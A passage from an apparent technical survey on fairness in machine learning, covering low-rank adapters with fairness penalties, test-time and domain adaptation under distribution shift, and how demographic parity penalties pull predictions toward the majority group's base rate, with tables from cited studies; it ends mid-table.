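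Retraining only the last layer may be too restrictive when the new task needs different features. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common compromise for large models. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so the layer uses W + AB. If W has d rows and k columns, a full update changes d × k numbers, while an adapter of rank r trains only r × (d + k). For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 8, this is about 12,000 numbers instead of 590,000.

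Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, add a penalty to adapters for image models:

total loss = task loss + λ × Σ (loss of group g − average loss of the groups)²

The formula sums over the groups in each batch, but the abstract describes the penalty as reducing the variance of the loss between classes. It therefore evens out performance between classes such as waterbirds and landbirds, rather than between people or backgrounds. The penalty also depends on errors, so it approaches zero when the loss of every class does.

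The Waterbirds results show that such a penalty may do little for a sensitive attribute it does not use. The table below gives equal opportunity gaps in percentage points, averaged over three runs, with background as the sensitive attribute. CLIP, DINO and ViT are pretrained image models.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Full, with penalty | Adapter | Adapter, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46.6 | 47.9 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
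| DINO | 52.9 | 52.4 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| ViT | 37.6 | 39.1 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

In this table, the penalty clearly helps only CLIP with an adapter, although Sukumaran and colleagues present it as a reliable improvement. Switching from full fine-tuning to an adapter reduces the gap for all three models, by up to 21 points for DINO. Results vary widely between runs for full fine-tuning of CLIP, so its smaller difference means little. Sukumaran and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between adapter rank and fairness, and performance dropped in many experiments at ranks below 4. A rank of 8 is therefore a reasonable starting point, with higher ranks only if the task requires them.

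Adapters also make it possible to divide the work between two organisations. Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, consider a developer who has task labels and an auditor who has sensitive labels, neither of whom may share them. The auditor trains an adapter to predict the sensitive attribute and sends only the adapter. The developer then trains a task adapter with an extra loss meant to keep it orthogonal to the auditor's, so that the task relies on different directions in the network. (The printed loss is smallest when the two adapters coincide, which is the opposite of orthogonal, so it is probably a misprint.)

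The most striking result of Kamalaruban and colleagues is on predicting baldness in CelebA, where the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 43.3 to 1.7 points. But their published rates imply that the test set contains only about three or four bald women, and that the ordinary adapter identified about half of them while the orthogonal one identified them all, a difference of roughly two photographs. For detecting smiles and judging age, where the cells are much larger, the orthogonality loss left the gap almost unchanged.

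### A separate correction on a frozen model

Sometimes the engineer can read a model's scores but cannot change its parameters, or does not want to risk damaging a model that already works. FRAPPÉ, a framework that Tifrea, Lahoti and colleagues published in 2024, leaves the original model frozen and trains a small additional model whose output is added to the original score:

new score = original score + correction

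One term of the loss keeps the new predictions close to the original ones, and the other is λ times a balance penalty such as MinDiff. The first term compares only predictions, so it needs no true labels. The correction depends on a person's features and not on their group, so the system needs no group labels to make predictions. An engineer can try many values of λ without retraining the original model.

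This avoids fairness overfitting if two conditions hold. The correction must be too simple to memorise the rare cell, as a linear function of a few features usually is. It must also be trained on data that the original model did not train on. If the original model fits its training data perfectly, it has no error gap between groups on that data, so an error-based penalty gives the correction nothing to learn.

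### An order of work

These results suggest the following sequence for someone adapting a model with labelled data and known groups.

1. Divide the data by person, not by image or record, and count the examples in every cell. Reserve part of the rarest cell for choosing λ and another part for the final test, even though this leaves less for training.
2. Adapt the model without a penalty and compare the gap on the training data with the gap on held-out people. If the first is near zero and the second is not, an error-based penalty on the same training data will do little, whatever its λ.
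3. Freeze everything but the last layer and retrain it on balanced data, preferably with rare-cell examples that the frozen layers have never seen. This is cheap enough to repeat many times, and it gives a baseline that any penalty has to beat.
4. Add the penalty, with each cell's errors divided by the size of that cell, and raise λ from a small value. The training gap should shrink gradually. If it is already zero at λ = 0, reduce the number of trainable parameters or features first.
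5. If the held-out gap is still too large, try an early block or a low-rank adapter. Stop training when the held-out task loss stops improving, and give the version without a penalty the same early stopping and the same amount of tuning.
6. If the model's parameters are out of reach, train a small correction on its scores instead, using data that the model has not seen.
7. If the training gap closes but the held-out gap remains in every version, collect more examples of the rare cell before trying overcompensation, since the same examples are needed to estimate how far to overcompensate.

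## Adapting to new data without labels

Every step in this sequence needs labels for the new data, and often there are none. A hospital that buys a tumour detector may have thousands of its own scans that no pathologist has reviewed. If it also has the detector's original labelled scans, it can train on both sets together. This is called domain adaptation, with the labelled data as the source and the new data as the target. In test-time adaptation, the model comes without its training data and is updated on each batch of unlabelled inputs as it makes predictions.

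### Which gaps change when the population changes

A model that was balanced on the source may or may not stay balanced on the target. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, classify shifts by what changes:

- Demographic shift: the groups' shares of the population change.
- Label shift: the base rates change, but positives and negatives in each group look the same as before.
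- Covariate shift: people's features change, but people with the same features have the same chance of being positive as before.

Most real shifts combine several of these.

If only the group mix changes, every gap between groups stays the same, because the criteria compare rates calculated within each group. The best penalty weight λ still changes, because its effect depends on the share of people in each combination of group and class.

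Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that if only the base rates change, equalized odds still holds but demographic parity may not. True and false positive rates depend only on what positives and negatives look like, while the share of a group that gets a positive prediction also depends on how many of each there are. For example, one classifier in the first section's table reached parity by accepting every positive in both groups plus 200 of group B's 900 negatives, so it accepts 30% of each group. If B's base rate rises from 10% to 20%, it accepts 38% of B, which opens a parity gap of 8 points, but its equalized odds gap stays at 22 points.

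For a classifier that is better than random in both groups, parity survives only if the changes in base rates happen to cancel:

change in A × (TPR − FPR in A) = change in B × (TPR − FPR in B)

Parity can be lost even when both base rates change in the same proportion, contrary to another remark by Asiaee and Aryan. If both base rates double in the example, the classifier accepts 60% of A and 38% of B.

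The guarantee for equalized odds fails if the positives look different in the new data. Suppose a detector finds all advanced tumours and 60% of early ones. If half of the tumours in group B are advanced, the detector's true positive rate for that group is 80%. If a new screening programme catches B's tumours sooner, so that only a quarter are advanced, the rate falls to 70%.

### What a penalty can use in place of labels

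Demographic parity is easy to penalise without labels, because the penalty needs only predictions and group membership. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) lists existing methods by the labels they need, and almost all the methods for equalized odds need true labels. An engineer who wants to penalise the equal opportunity gap on the target data usually has to use pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as true labels.

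Pseudo-labels hide the errors that the penalty should correct, because they are the model's own predictions. Everyone labelled positive was predicted positive, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group and the gap between groups is always zero. Comparing average scores instead of decisions still leaves the people the model missed out of the positive group. The fine-tuned model of Sagawa and colleagues recognised 41.1% of blond men. At that rate, it would find 570 of the 1,387 blond men in the CelebA training images and label the other 817 "not blond". An equalized odds penalty would then pull their scores towards those of women who are not blond.

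False positives also make up a larger share of a rare cell. If the model wrongly labels 1% of non-blond people as blond, it adds 669 non-blond men to the 570 blond men it correctly identified, so more than half of its "blond men" are not blond. With the same error rate, if it finds 90% of blond women, only about 3% of its "blond women" are errors. Using probabilities instead of hard labels, as Chzhen and colleagues do, reduces both problems, but those probabilities are least reliable just after a shift.

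Inferring group membership causes similar trouble. Suppose a program infers each person's group with 90% accuracy in both groups. When B is 10% of the population, half of the people assigned to B belong to A. If the program's mistakes are unrelated to the model's predictions, a true parity gap of 20 points is measured as about 10. With two equally large groups, it would be measured as 16. The penalty still pushes the true gap toward zero, but a penalty on the squared gap has only about a quarter of its intended strength. If the mistakes are related to the predictions, the measured gap can be zero when the true gap is not. A program that takes long blond hair as a sign that someone is a woman would make this kind of mistake.

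### Matching groups and matching domains

An early attempt to carry balance from source to target is that of Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*. Their objective has two penalties:

total loss = task loss + λ₁ × distance between groups + λ₂ × distance between source and target

Both distances are the MMD between predictions, and both use only people whose true label is negative, because the aim is to equalise false positive rates. The first compares groups within the source, and the second, the transfer term, compares the source with the target. The method needs a small target sample with labels and group membership, so it suits an engineer who has a few target labels rather than none.

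The theory behind it bounds the gap on the target by the sum of the gap on the source, half the distance between source and target for A's negatives, half the same distance for B's negatives, and terms for limited data and for how well any one classifier could do on both domains. B's distance counts as much as A's, however small B is. In one simulation by Schumann and colleagues, with 900 people in the majority and 100 in the minority, the minority's positives and negatives swapped places in the target. The classifier's false positive rate was then close to 0% for the majority and close to 100% for the minority.

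Ordinary domain adaptation ignores groups and compares the whole source with the whole target, so a shift in a rare group barely affects the comparison. Suppose groups A and B have the same distribution of scores in the source, and only B's scores change in the target. If B is 10% of the people compared, the pooled squared MMD is 1% of the squared MMD for B alone.

When the group mix differs between domains, a pooled transfer term can also cancel the effect of the group term. The risk is greater without target labels, because the transfer term must then compare everyone instead of only the negatives. Suppose the source has equal numbers from A and B, the target is 90% A and 10% B, and 30% of A and 10% of B are positive in both domains. A perfect classifier accepts 20% of the source and 28% of the target. The transfer term penalises this difference, although neither group has changed. If the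 model can tell source and target images apart, it can remove the difference by wrongly rejecting 8% of the target, all of them positives from A. A's true positive rate in the target then falls to 70%, while B's stays at 100%. The group term does not measure this 30-point gap, because it uses only source data.

Schumann and colleagues recommend either a separate transfer term for each group or samples balanced across the relevant cells, and they used balanced samples in their experiments. Balancing the groups fixes the example above, because the classifier would accept 20% of both samples. But if B's base rate has changed and there are no target labels, even a separate term for B pushes the model towards the old rate.

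The table gives the smallest gap in false positive rates, in percentage points, that each version achieved, averaged over 30 runs:

| Dataset and attributes | Labelled target examples per group | Group penalty on source | Group penalty on target | Both | Both, with transfer term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender to race | 50 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| | 1,000 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Adult, race to gender | 50 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
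| | 1,000 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| COMPAS, gender to race | 50 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| | 1,000 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| COMPAS, race to gender | 50 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| | 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The transfer term gave the smallest gap in 13 of 16 settings, including those with intermediate sample sizes. It helped most when target labels were scarce, and on the Adult dataset its advantage disappeared at 1,000 examples per group.

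These results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks had a single hidden layer, and the "domains" were two sensitive attributes in the same dataset, so the experiment tested whether balancing men and women also helps balance white and non-white people. It did not test a move to a new hospital. Taking the smallest gap also ignores how much accuracy each version lost to reach it.

### Using a few unlabelled samples

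Havaldar and colleagues need no target labels, but they do need to know each target person's group. Their method is for covariate shift, and its loss has three parts:

total loss = task loss on source + λ₁ × weighted entropy on target + λ₂ × distance between groups on target

The entropy of a prediction is low when the model is confident. Each target example's entropy is weighted by e^(−r), where r is how common such an example is in the source relative to the target, as estimated by a second network. An example a tenth as common in the source as in the target gets a weight of 0.90, and one three times as common gets 0.05. The model therefore has to become confident mainly about people who are rare in the source, since the labelled data already cover the rest.

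Havaldar and colleagues prove that the loss on the target is at most the loss on the source plus ε times the weighted entropy, provided that the model never underestimates a label's true probability by more than a factor of ε. They call this assumption mild, but if the model gives a probability of 1% to a label whose true probability is 50%, ε must be at least 50, which makes the bound of little use. Confident mistakes of this kind are a known risk of minimising entropy.

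The last term is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' internal features. It ignores labels, so a perfect match would force the groups to have equal rates of positive predictions, and Zhao and Gordon's bound gives the minimum error that would result. Havaldar and colleagues judge their method by equalized odds, which does not require equal rates, so the term's weight λ₂ should stay moderate when base rates differ.

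The method is most relevant to rare groups under asymmetric covariate shift, which is Havaldar and colleagues' term for a change in one group's features but not the other's. Suppose the few members of B in the source are all young, while the target includes members of B of all ages. Combining the source loss with feature matching on the target can then fail, because the matching places older members of B among members of A, in a region where the classifier has learned only from A's labels. The classifier has not learned how the features in that region relate to B's labels.

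Havaldar and colleagues tested their method on four tabular datasets, with 50 runs each. On most of them, they report equalized odds gaps 1.3 to 2 times smaller than those of rival methods at the same accuracy. On Adult, their method had an error of about 15% and a gap of about 7.5 points. They created the shifts artificially by choosing which people went into the test set, and each dataset has only two groups.

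### How minimising entropy makes a model collapse

Test-time adaptation has no labelled loss to constrain the model, so it usually minimises the entropy of the model's predictions. Tent, which many other methods build on, does this by adjusting only the scale and shift parameters in the network's normalisation layers.

Minimising entropy makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicts. Suppose a batch has 85 scans with a predicted tumour probability of 0.3 and 15 with a probability of 0.7. Minimising entropy pushes the first set down and the second up, but all the scans share the same parameters, so their predictions can't move separately. If the model adjusts one shift that affects every score equally, the 85 downward pushes outweigh the 15 upward ones, and all 100 scores fall. The next batch starts with fewer positive predictions, so the imbalance grows until the model classifies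 every scan as normal.

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that the skew is already present before adaptation begins. They trained a network to find breast cancer in tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to others. At one new hospital, where half of the images showed tumours, the network found tumours in 37% of them before adaptation and 48% after entropy minimisation. At another, where about half of the images also showed tumours, the share fell from 15% to 0%. The class that takes over is therefore the one the model already predicts too often, which need not be common in the actual data.

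A class that really is common can also come to dominate the predictions. In *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*, Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues adapted a small network to noisy images that all showed the same handwritten digit. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the network began to mistake other digits for that one. They attribute this to the shift parameters, which drift towards the common class and raise its score for every input.

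A drift towards one class can hurt some groups sooner than others. Suppose a model assigns every blond woman a 0.90 probability of being blond and every blond man 0.55. If adaptation lowers everyone's log-odds by 0.25, the women's probability falls to 0.88 and the men's to 0.49, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model now misclassifies all the blond men. *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* warns that minimising entropy can amplify spurious correlations when classes share visual features. The link between sex and hair colour in CelebA is an obvious candidate for this effect.

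A parity penalty does not prevent collapse, because a model that rejects everyone with full confidence has zero prediction entropy and no gap between groups.

### Half positives in both groups

Many methods prevent collapse by adding a term that balances the predicted classes, such as the diversity term from the first section, which favours 50% positive predictions overall. If the method also uses a parity penalty, the model can satisfy both terms only by predicting positive for half of each group.

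In the invented population, this makes the model misclassify at least 20% of group A and 40% of group B, because only 30% of A and 10% of B are positive. Even if the model accepts every true positive, it must wrongly accept 29% of A's negatives and 44% of B's, so two terms that each seem fair together create an equalized odds gap of 16 points.

Replacing the 50% target with the true overall base rate of 28% lowers the unavoidable error to 2% in A but only to 18% in B, because A has most of the examples and the overall rate is therefore close to A's. Only separate targets of 30% for A and 10% for B force no errors, and these are incompatible with a parity penalty, which pushes both groups toward the same rate.

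### Recent methods for unbalanced streams

Nielen and colleagues use a gentler correction called Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR). It multiplies each example's entropy by

1 / (number of classes × share of predictions in the example's predicted class)

If the model classifies 85% of scans as normal and 15% as tumours, each scan classified as normal gets a weight of 0.59 and each scan classified as a tumour gets 3.33. With these weights, the upward and downward pushes in the batch described above cancel exactly. For small batches, DSBR uses a running average of the predicted shares.

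DSBR treats every skew in the model's predictions as a bias, even a correct one, though it does not force the model to predict each class equally often. If the model correctly calls 10% of people positive, each of those people still gets nine times the weight of each person it calls negative. DSBR helped least on the most unbalanced of the four medical datasets. The table shows balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) in per cent for a convolutional network. Imbalance is the ratio of the largest class's size to the smallest's in the most uneven part of each dataset.

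| Dataset | Imbalance | No adaptation | Tent | DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue from five hospitals | 1.0 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 96.5 |
| Tissue from four cancers | 1.7 | 86.6 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| Mammograms | 5.2 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 62.7 |
| Brain tumour MRI | 28.3 | 42.9 | 44.3 | 44.0 |

Nielen and colleagues attribute the weak result on brain tumours to a poor starting model, trained on little data. Four datasets are too few to separate this explanation from the effect of imbalance. The researchers also tested DSBR on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, after making the classes very unequal in size. DSBR raised a vision transformer's balanced accuracy by 14 points, compared with 6 for Tent and 16 for ROID, a rival method.

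On the medical data, DSBR improved the convolutional network's balanced accuracy by 4.2 points on average but its AUC by only 0.2. This suggests that DSBR mostly moves the boundary between the classes and does little to improve how well the model separates them.

Weerasinghe and colleagues estimate how common each class is instead of assuming that all classes are equally common. The estimate uses the square roots of the predicted counts, so counts of 90 and 10 become shares of 75% and 25%. Before computing the entropy, they add τ × log(estimated share) to each class's score, where τ sets the strength of the correction. This counteracts the drift of the shift parameters. On ImageNet-C with some classes missing, the correction raised Tent's average accuracy from 23.7% to 34.4%. However, one estimate covers the whole stream, so a rare group with a different base rate barely influences it.

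SAR², a method by Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, works on the network's features. It stores an average feature vector for each class, takes the average of these vectors, and trains the network to be as uncertain as possible about that central point. Each class counts once, however common it is. On ImageNet-C images sorted by class, so that the model sees one class at a time, Niu and colleagues report these accuracies in per cent:

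| Network | No adaptation | Tent | SAR (earlier version) | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 30.6 | 22.0 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| Vision transformer | 29.9 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 64.6 |

Every class is equally common over the whole stream, so this tests temporary imbalance rather than a class that is rare throughout. With two classes, the central point is halfway between their averages. If the classes are bell-shaped with the same spread, the midpoint is the best boundary only when they are equally common. In the invented population, if the averages are two standard deviations apart, a boundary at the midpoint accepts 36% of A and 23% of B. That is much better than accepting 50% of each, but it misclassifies 16% of B, while rejecting everyone would misclassify 10%.

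*Long-tailed Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for adapting models such as CLIP when some classes stay rare. The method gives rare classes extra information from other classes, adds small trainable connections that keep classes apart, and penalises excessive confidence in common classes. The paper reports better accuracy and class balance than earlier methods on 15 datasets.

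The results for all four methods concern classes, not sensitive groups, and a model can do well on a class while failing on one of its cells. Only 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training images are men. If a model recognises 95% of blond women and 41% of blond men, its accuracy on the blond class is still 92%. An engineer who uses one of these methods on people therefore has to measure accuracy on each cell.

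### Estimating each group's base rate

Separate targets for A and B require an estimate of each group's base rate in the new data. Asiaee and Aryan show that this is possible without new labels if only the base rates have changed. The true and false positive rates from the source still apply, so for each group

new base rate = (new positive rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For example, a classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% used to accept 17% of B. If it now accepts 24%, B's base rate has risen from 10% to 20%.

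The engineer can then correct each person's probability. Group B's odds of being positive have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, so every member's odds are multiplied by 2.25, and a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.60. Asiaee and Aryan use the corrected probabilities to choose a new threshold for each group that restores demographic parity. An engineer who prefers equalized odds could use the same estimates as class-balance targets.

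The estimate is rough for a rare group. Suppose the source has 10 positives and 90 negatives from B, and the target has 100 unlabelled members of B. If B's true base rate is still 10%, the standard error of the estimate is about 7 percentage points. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, because the source rates are uncertain too. Labelling 100 random members of B in the new data would reduce it to 3 points, without assuming anything about how the population has changed.

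## What the penalty does when one group is much larger

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. If the groups' base rates differ, a single rate cannot match them all, even when the base rates are known. When one group is much larger, the model that satisfies parity with the fewest errors uses a rate close to that group's base rate. The parity gap closes and overall accuracy barely changes, but the smaller group's error can rise steeply.

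### Where the shared rate settles

In the invented population, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, with base rates of 30% and 10%. Suppose a model gives positive predictions to the same share r of each group. A group's error is at least the distance between r and its base rate, so the error over everyone is at least

0.9 × |r − 0.30| + 0.1 × |r − 0.10|

Between 10% and 30%, raising r by one point lowers the first term by 0.9 points and raises the second by 0.1. The sum is therefore smallest at r = 30%. The table gives the lowest possible errors in per cent.

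| Shared positive rate | Error in A | Error in B | Error over everyone | Error over everyone if the groups were equal in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 28 (overall base rate) | 2 | 18 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 30 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

At 30%, the parity gap is zero and the overall error can be as low as 2%, but B's error is at least 20%. A predictor reaches these minimum errors only if it makes no mistakes beyond those parity requires, like the one in the first section's table that accepts all of B's positives and 200 of its negatives.

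Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, give the formula for any number of groups and classes. With a yes-or-no label, the best shared rate is the median of the groups' base rates, weighted by group size. A group with more than half of the population always determines that median, but the largest group may not if it has less than half. For example, if three groups make up 45%, 35% and 20% of the population and have base rates of 10%, 20% and 50%, the best shared rate is 20%, the base rate of the second-largest group.

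The strength of the pull depends on the size of the majority. If A had 51% of the population, 30% would still be the best shared rate, but overall error would be only 0.4 points lower than at 10%, and noise in training could easily outweigh that difference.

The kind of error depends on which group has the higher base rate. Here, B's extra errors are all false positives. If B's base rate were 50%, a shared rate of 30% would instead leave at least 40% of its positives undetected, which would be much worse in a screening programme.

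A penalty of λ times the gap has the same effect as an exact requirement once λ is large enough. Narrowing the gap by one point adds 0.1 points of overall error if B's predictions change and 0.9 points if A's do. Any λ above 0.1 therefore closes the gap completely by changing only B's predictions.

### The theorem and its conditions

Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove that this pull towards the majority is general under four assumptions:

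- One group makes up more than half of the population, with a share of 1/2 + δ.
- The features and the group together fully determine the label.
- The model can be any prediction rule, including one that uses the group or makes random choices.
- Training finds the rule with the lowest error rate among those whose parity gap is within a limit.

For two groups and a yes-or-no label, their measure of the gap is twice the parity gap. If g is the limit on the parity gap itself, the theorem states that each group's positive rate in the best model lies within

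(1 + 1/(2δ)) × g

of the majority's base rate. When g is zero, every group gets exactly the majority's base rate, however slim the majority.

The proof compares the best model with one that gives every group the majority's rate. Moving the shared rate a distance d from the majority's adds (1/2 + δ) × d to the error through the majority and removes at most (1/2 − δ) × d through everyone else, so the error rises by at least 2δ × d. The small gap that the limit allows can offset only a limited increase, so d must be small.

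In the invented population δ is 0.4, so a limit of 2 points keeps both groups within 4.5 points of 30%. The bound is loose here, since the best model accepts 30% of A and 28% of B. For a majority of 55%, the same limit allows a distance of 22 points, which hardly restricts the acceptance rates.

Lei and colleagues prove only a weaker result for penalties based on mutual information, maximal correlation (the highest correlation obtainable by transforming the prediction and the group) and a related chi-squared measure. For these penalties, the theorem bounds the average distance from the majority's base rate, weighted by group size, not each group's distance. The average can be 2 points even if B stays at its original 10%, because B is 20 points away but has a weight of only 0.1.

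These measures also become smaller when a group is rare. In the invented population, the perfect classifier, with its 20-point parity gap, has a mutual information of 0.011 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), compared with 0.032 if the groups were equal in size. A limit of 0.011 nats would therefore force no change to this classifier.

### When the features do not determine the label

The second assumption almost never holds in practice. Lei and colleagues replace it with a condition that allows noisy labels. Under this condition, knowing a person's features must multiply the chance of each label by the same factor in every group. They could not check this in their experiments, and it is very restrictive for a yes-or-no label. Suppose a feature doubles the chance of being positive, from 30% to 60% in A and from 10% to 20% in B. The chance of being negative then falls from 70% to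 40% in A, a factor of 0.57, and from 90% to 80% in B, a factor of 0.89. When base rates differ, the factors can match only if the features add no information about the label beyond what group membership gives. Another version of the theorem allows small departures from the condition, but features that are useful for predicting the label cause large ones.

The result of Xian and colleagues covers noisy labels without this condition and shows that the pull can remain. Suppose the only available feature is a test that comes back positive for 80% of people who are truly positive and 10% of people who are truly negative, in both groups. Without a penalty, the model accepts the 31% of A who test positive, with an error of 13%. In B, only 47% of those who test positive are truly positive, so the model makes the fewest errors by rejecting everyone, with an error of 10%.

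Under parity, the best shared acceptance rate is 31%, the rate at which the model already accepted A. To reach it in B, the model has to accept everyone who tested positive, plus another 14% of the group from among those who tested negative. B's error rises from 10% to 24% and A's stays at 13%, while overall error rises only from 12.7% to 14.1%.

If the larger group, A, has many borderline cases, its predictions change instead of those of the smaller group, B. Rejecting a member of A who has a 52% chance of being positive adds only 0.04 expected errors, while accepting a member of B who tested negative adds about 0.95. Changing A's predictions then adds fewer expected errors, even after multiplying by the group sizes. The small group's share of the adjustment therefore depends on the data as well as on the group sizes.

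The best common distribution also depends on the loss. According to Xian and colleagues, two teams (Le Gouic and others, and Chzhen and others) showed in 2020 that if a model predicts a score and training minimises squared error, this distribution is a size-weighted average instead of a median. In the invented population its mean is 0.28, so A's average score moves by 0.02 and B's by 0.18. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) also weights groups by size when it adjusts a trained model's scores, because this changes the predictions least in total. When one group makes up more than half of the population, its own distribution minimises the total change, so an exact adjustment could leave that group's scores unchanged and move only the others.

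Lei and colleagues exclude equalized odds from their findings. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds even when base rates differ, so the difference alone does not make errors necessary. With the imperfect test, accepting everyone who tests positive satisfies equalized odds exactly. This is still the majority's preferred rule, but it raises B's error only from 10% to 11%. The increase in error would be larger if the test worked less well in one group, since equalized odds would then require the model to perform equally in both.

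### What happened on census, court and face data

Lei and colleagues tested the prediction on samples in which one group made up 80% of both the training and the test data. The majority group was non-white defendants in COMPAS and men in Adult. They trained neural networks with a penalty on a smoothed estimate of the parity gap, and logistic regressions with a penalty on maximal correlation. The table shows the percentage of the majority and of the minority that received positive predictions. The "worst-case" columns show results for a remedy described below.

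| Data and model | Rates, no penalty | Rates, penalty | Rates, worst-case | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Accuracy, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, network | 54.0 / 25.3 | 53.7 / 51.0 | 38.4 / 37.5 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 66.0 |
| COMPAS, regression | 53.0 / 25.5 | 51.9 / 49.8 | 40.7 / 39.0 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| Adult, network | 26.0 / 7.7 | 25.0 / 22.7 | 16.6 / 15.4 | 85.1 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
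| Adult, regression | 32.5 / 11.9 | 32.1 / 30.2 | 23.8 / 21.7 | 82.0 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

The penalty changed the majority's rate by at most about one point and the minority's by 15 to 26 points. On COMPAS, if a positive prediction means reoffending, the penalty doubled the share of white defendants whom the network predicted would reoffend. These results support the theorem's prediction well, even though real labels break its assumptions.

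Overall accuracy fell by only 1.1 to 1.9 points, but the minority is a fifth of the test data, so its own loss could be much larger. If the Adult network's accuracy for men did not change, its accuracy for women must have fallen by 9.5 points. Lei and colleagues do not report accuracy by group in this experiment, so that figure is only an estimate. It is plausible because the penalised network predicted that 23% of women in Adult earn more than $50,000, when only about 11% do.

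An experiment on CelebA reversed the usual task, with sex as the label and blond hair as the sensitive attribute, and set the share of blond people to 80%. Most blond people in CelebA are women. A penalty on mutual information raised the share of non-blond people whom the network classified as women from 57.3% to 98.8%. So the pull can be very strong even with a measure for which the theorem gives only the weaker bound.

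Lei and colleagues say overall accuracy was almost unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with these rates. About 52% of non-blond people in CelebA are women. If the sample kept that mix, at least 47% of the predictions for non-blond people were wrong, which is enough to account for 9 points of overall error.

### Optimising for the worst mix of groups

To weaken the pull, Lei and colleagues train the model for the worst case over group proportions, within some distance of the real ones:

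minimise over models the maximum over nearby group proportions of (error under those proportions + λ × dependence between prediction and group)

Each training step first updates the model to lower this loss. It then gives more weight to the group that raises the loss most, and brings the weights back within the permitted distance of the real proportions.

If the groups in the invented population can be in any proportion, the worst case at a shared rate r is the larger of the two groups' errors, |r − 30| and |r − 10|. This is lowest at 20%, where both errors are 10%. Compared with a shared rate of 30%, B has 100 fewer errors and A has 900 more, in a population of 10,000. The remedy spreads errors more evenly between the groups, but adds many errors overall when one group is large. It does not remove the conflict between the base rates, because Zhao and Gordon's bound on the sum of the two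 error rates still applies.

A small permitted distance has no effect in this example, because 30% remains the best shared rate as long as A makes up more than half of the population in every mix considered. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, the rates instead moved gradually from the majority's rate towards the midpoint between the two groups as the permitted range widened. At the setting in the table, the remedy lowered accuracy by a further 0.5 to 1.0 points. This is a much smaller loss than in the noise-free example, probably because many real predictions are borderline and changing them loses little accuracy.

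The same problem can discourage organisations from training a model together. In federated learning, several organisations (clients) train a shared model without pooling their data. Lei and colleagues divided Adult among four clients with 3,000 training examples each. They describe Client 1 as 80% women and the others as 20% women, and they ran a similar test on CelebA with five clients. These are the accuracies in per cent:

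| Training | Adult: Client 1 | Other clients | CelebA: Client 1 | Other clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, no penalty | 82.5 | 90.3 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Joint, parity penalty | 74.8 | 89.9 | 65.6 | 88.8 |
| Joint, penalty with worst-case remedy | 79.3 | 89.6 | 69.0 | 88.1 |
| Each client alone, penalty | 79.0 | 88.2 | 69.7 | 87.6 |

With the ordinary penalty, Client 1 did worse in the joint model than it would have alone, while the other clients did slightly better. The remedy made up most of Client 1's shortfall on both datasets. On Adult, it raised Client 1's accuracy just above that of its own model, but the parity gap was larger than with the ordinary penalty (4.1 points versus 2.2). On CelebA, Client 1 would still have done slightly better alone.

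The Adult accuracies suggest that the description may have swapped the sexes. About 31% of men and 11% of women in the full dataset are high earners. A model that labeled everyone a low earner would therefore be about 85% accurate on a client with 80% women, which is better than the 82.5% that Client 1 got without a penalty. If Client 1 had mostly men, the experiment would still show the same pull, because Client 1's majority would still differ from the whole network's.

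### A test with one group cut to 5%

A penalty can still lower the quantity it penalises when a group is even rarer. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's internal features into a part for making predictions and a part for holding information about the sensitive attribute. It reduces the first part's dependence on the attribute, measured by a normalised form of HSIC, and increases the second part's. Only the first part reaches the classifier.

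The method was tested on CelebA, with sex as the attribute and the "attractive" label as the class. In one experiment, the training data was resampled so that one sex made up 5% of it, and every method's settings were left unchanged. The test photographs kept CelebA's ordinary mix of about 58% women and 42% men. The gaps are given in percentage points, averaged over five runs. The equalized odds figures appear to be the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

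| Method | Parity gap, ordinary training mix | Parity gap, 95/5 mix | Equalized odds, ordinary mix | Equalized odds, 95/5 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
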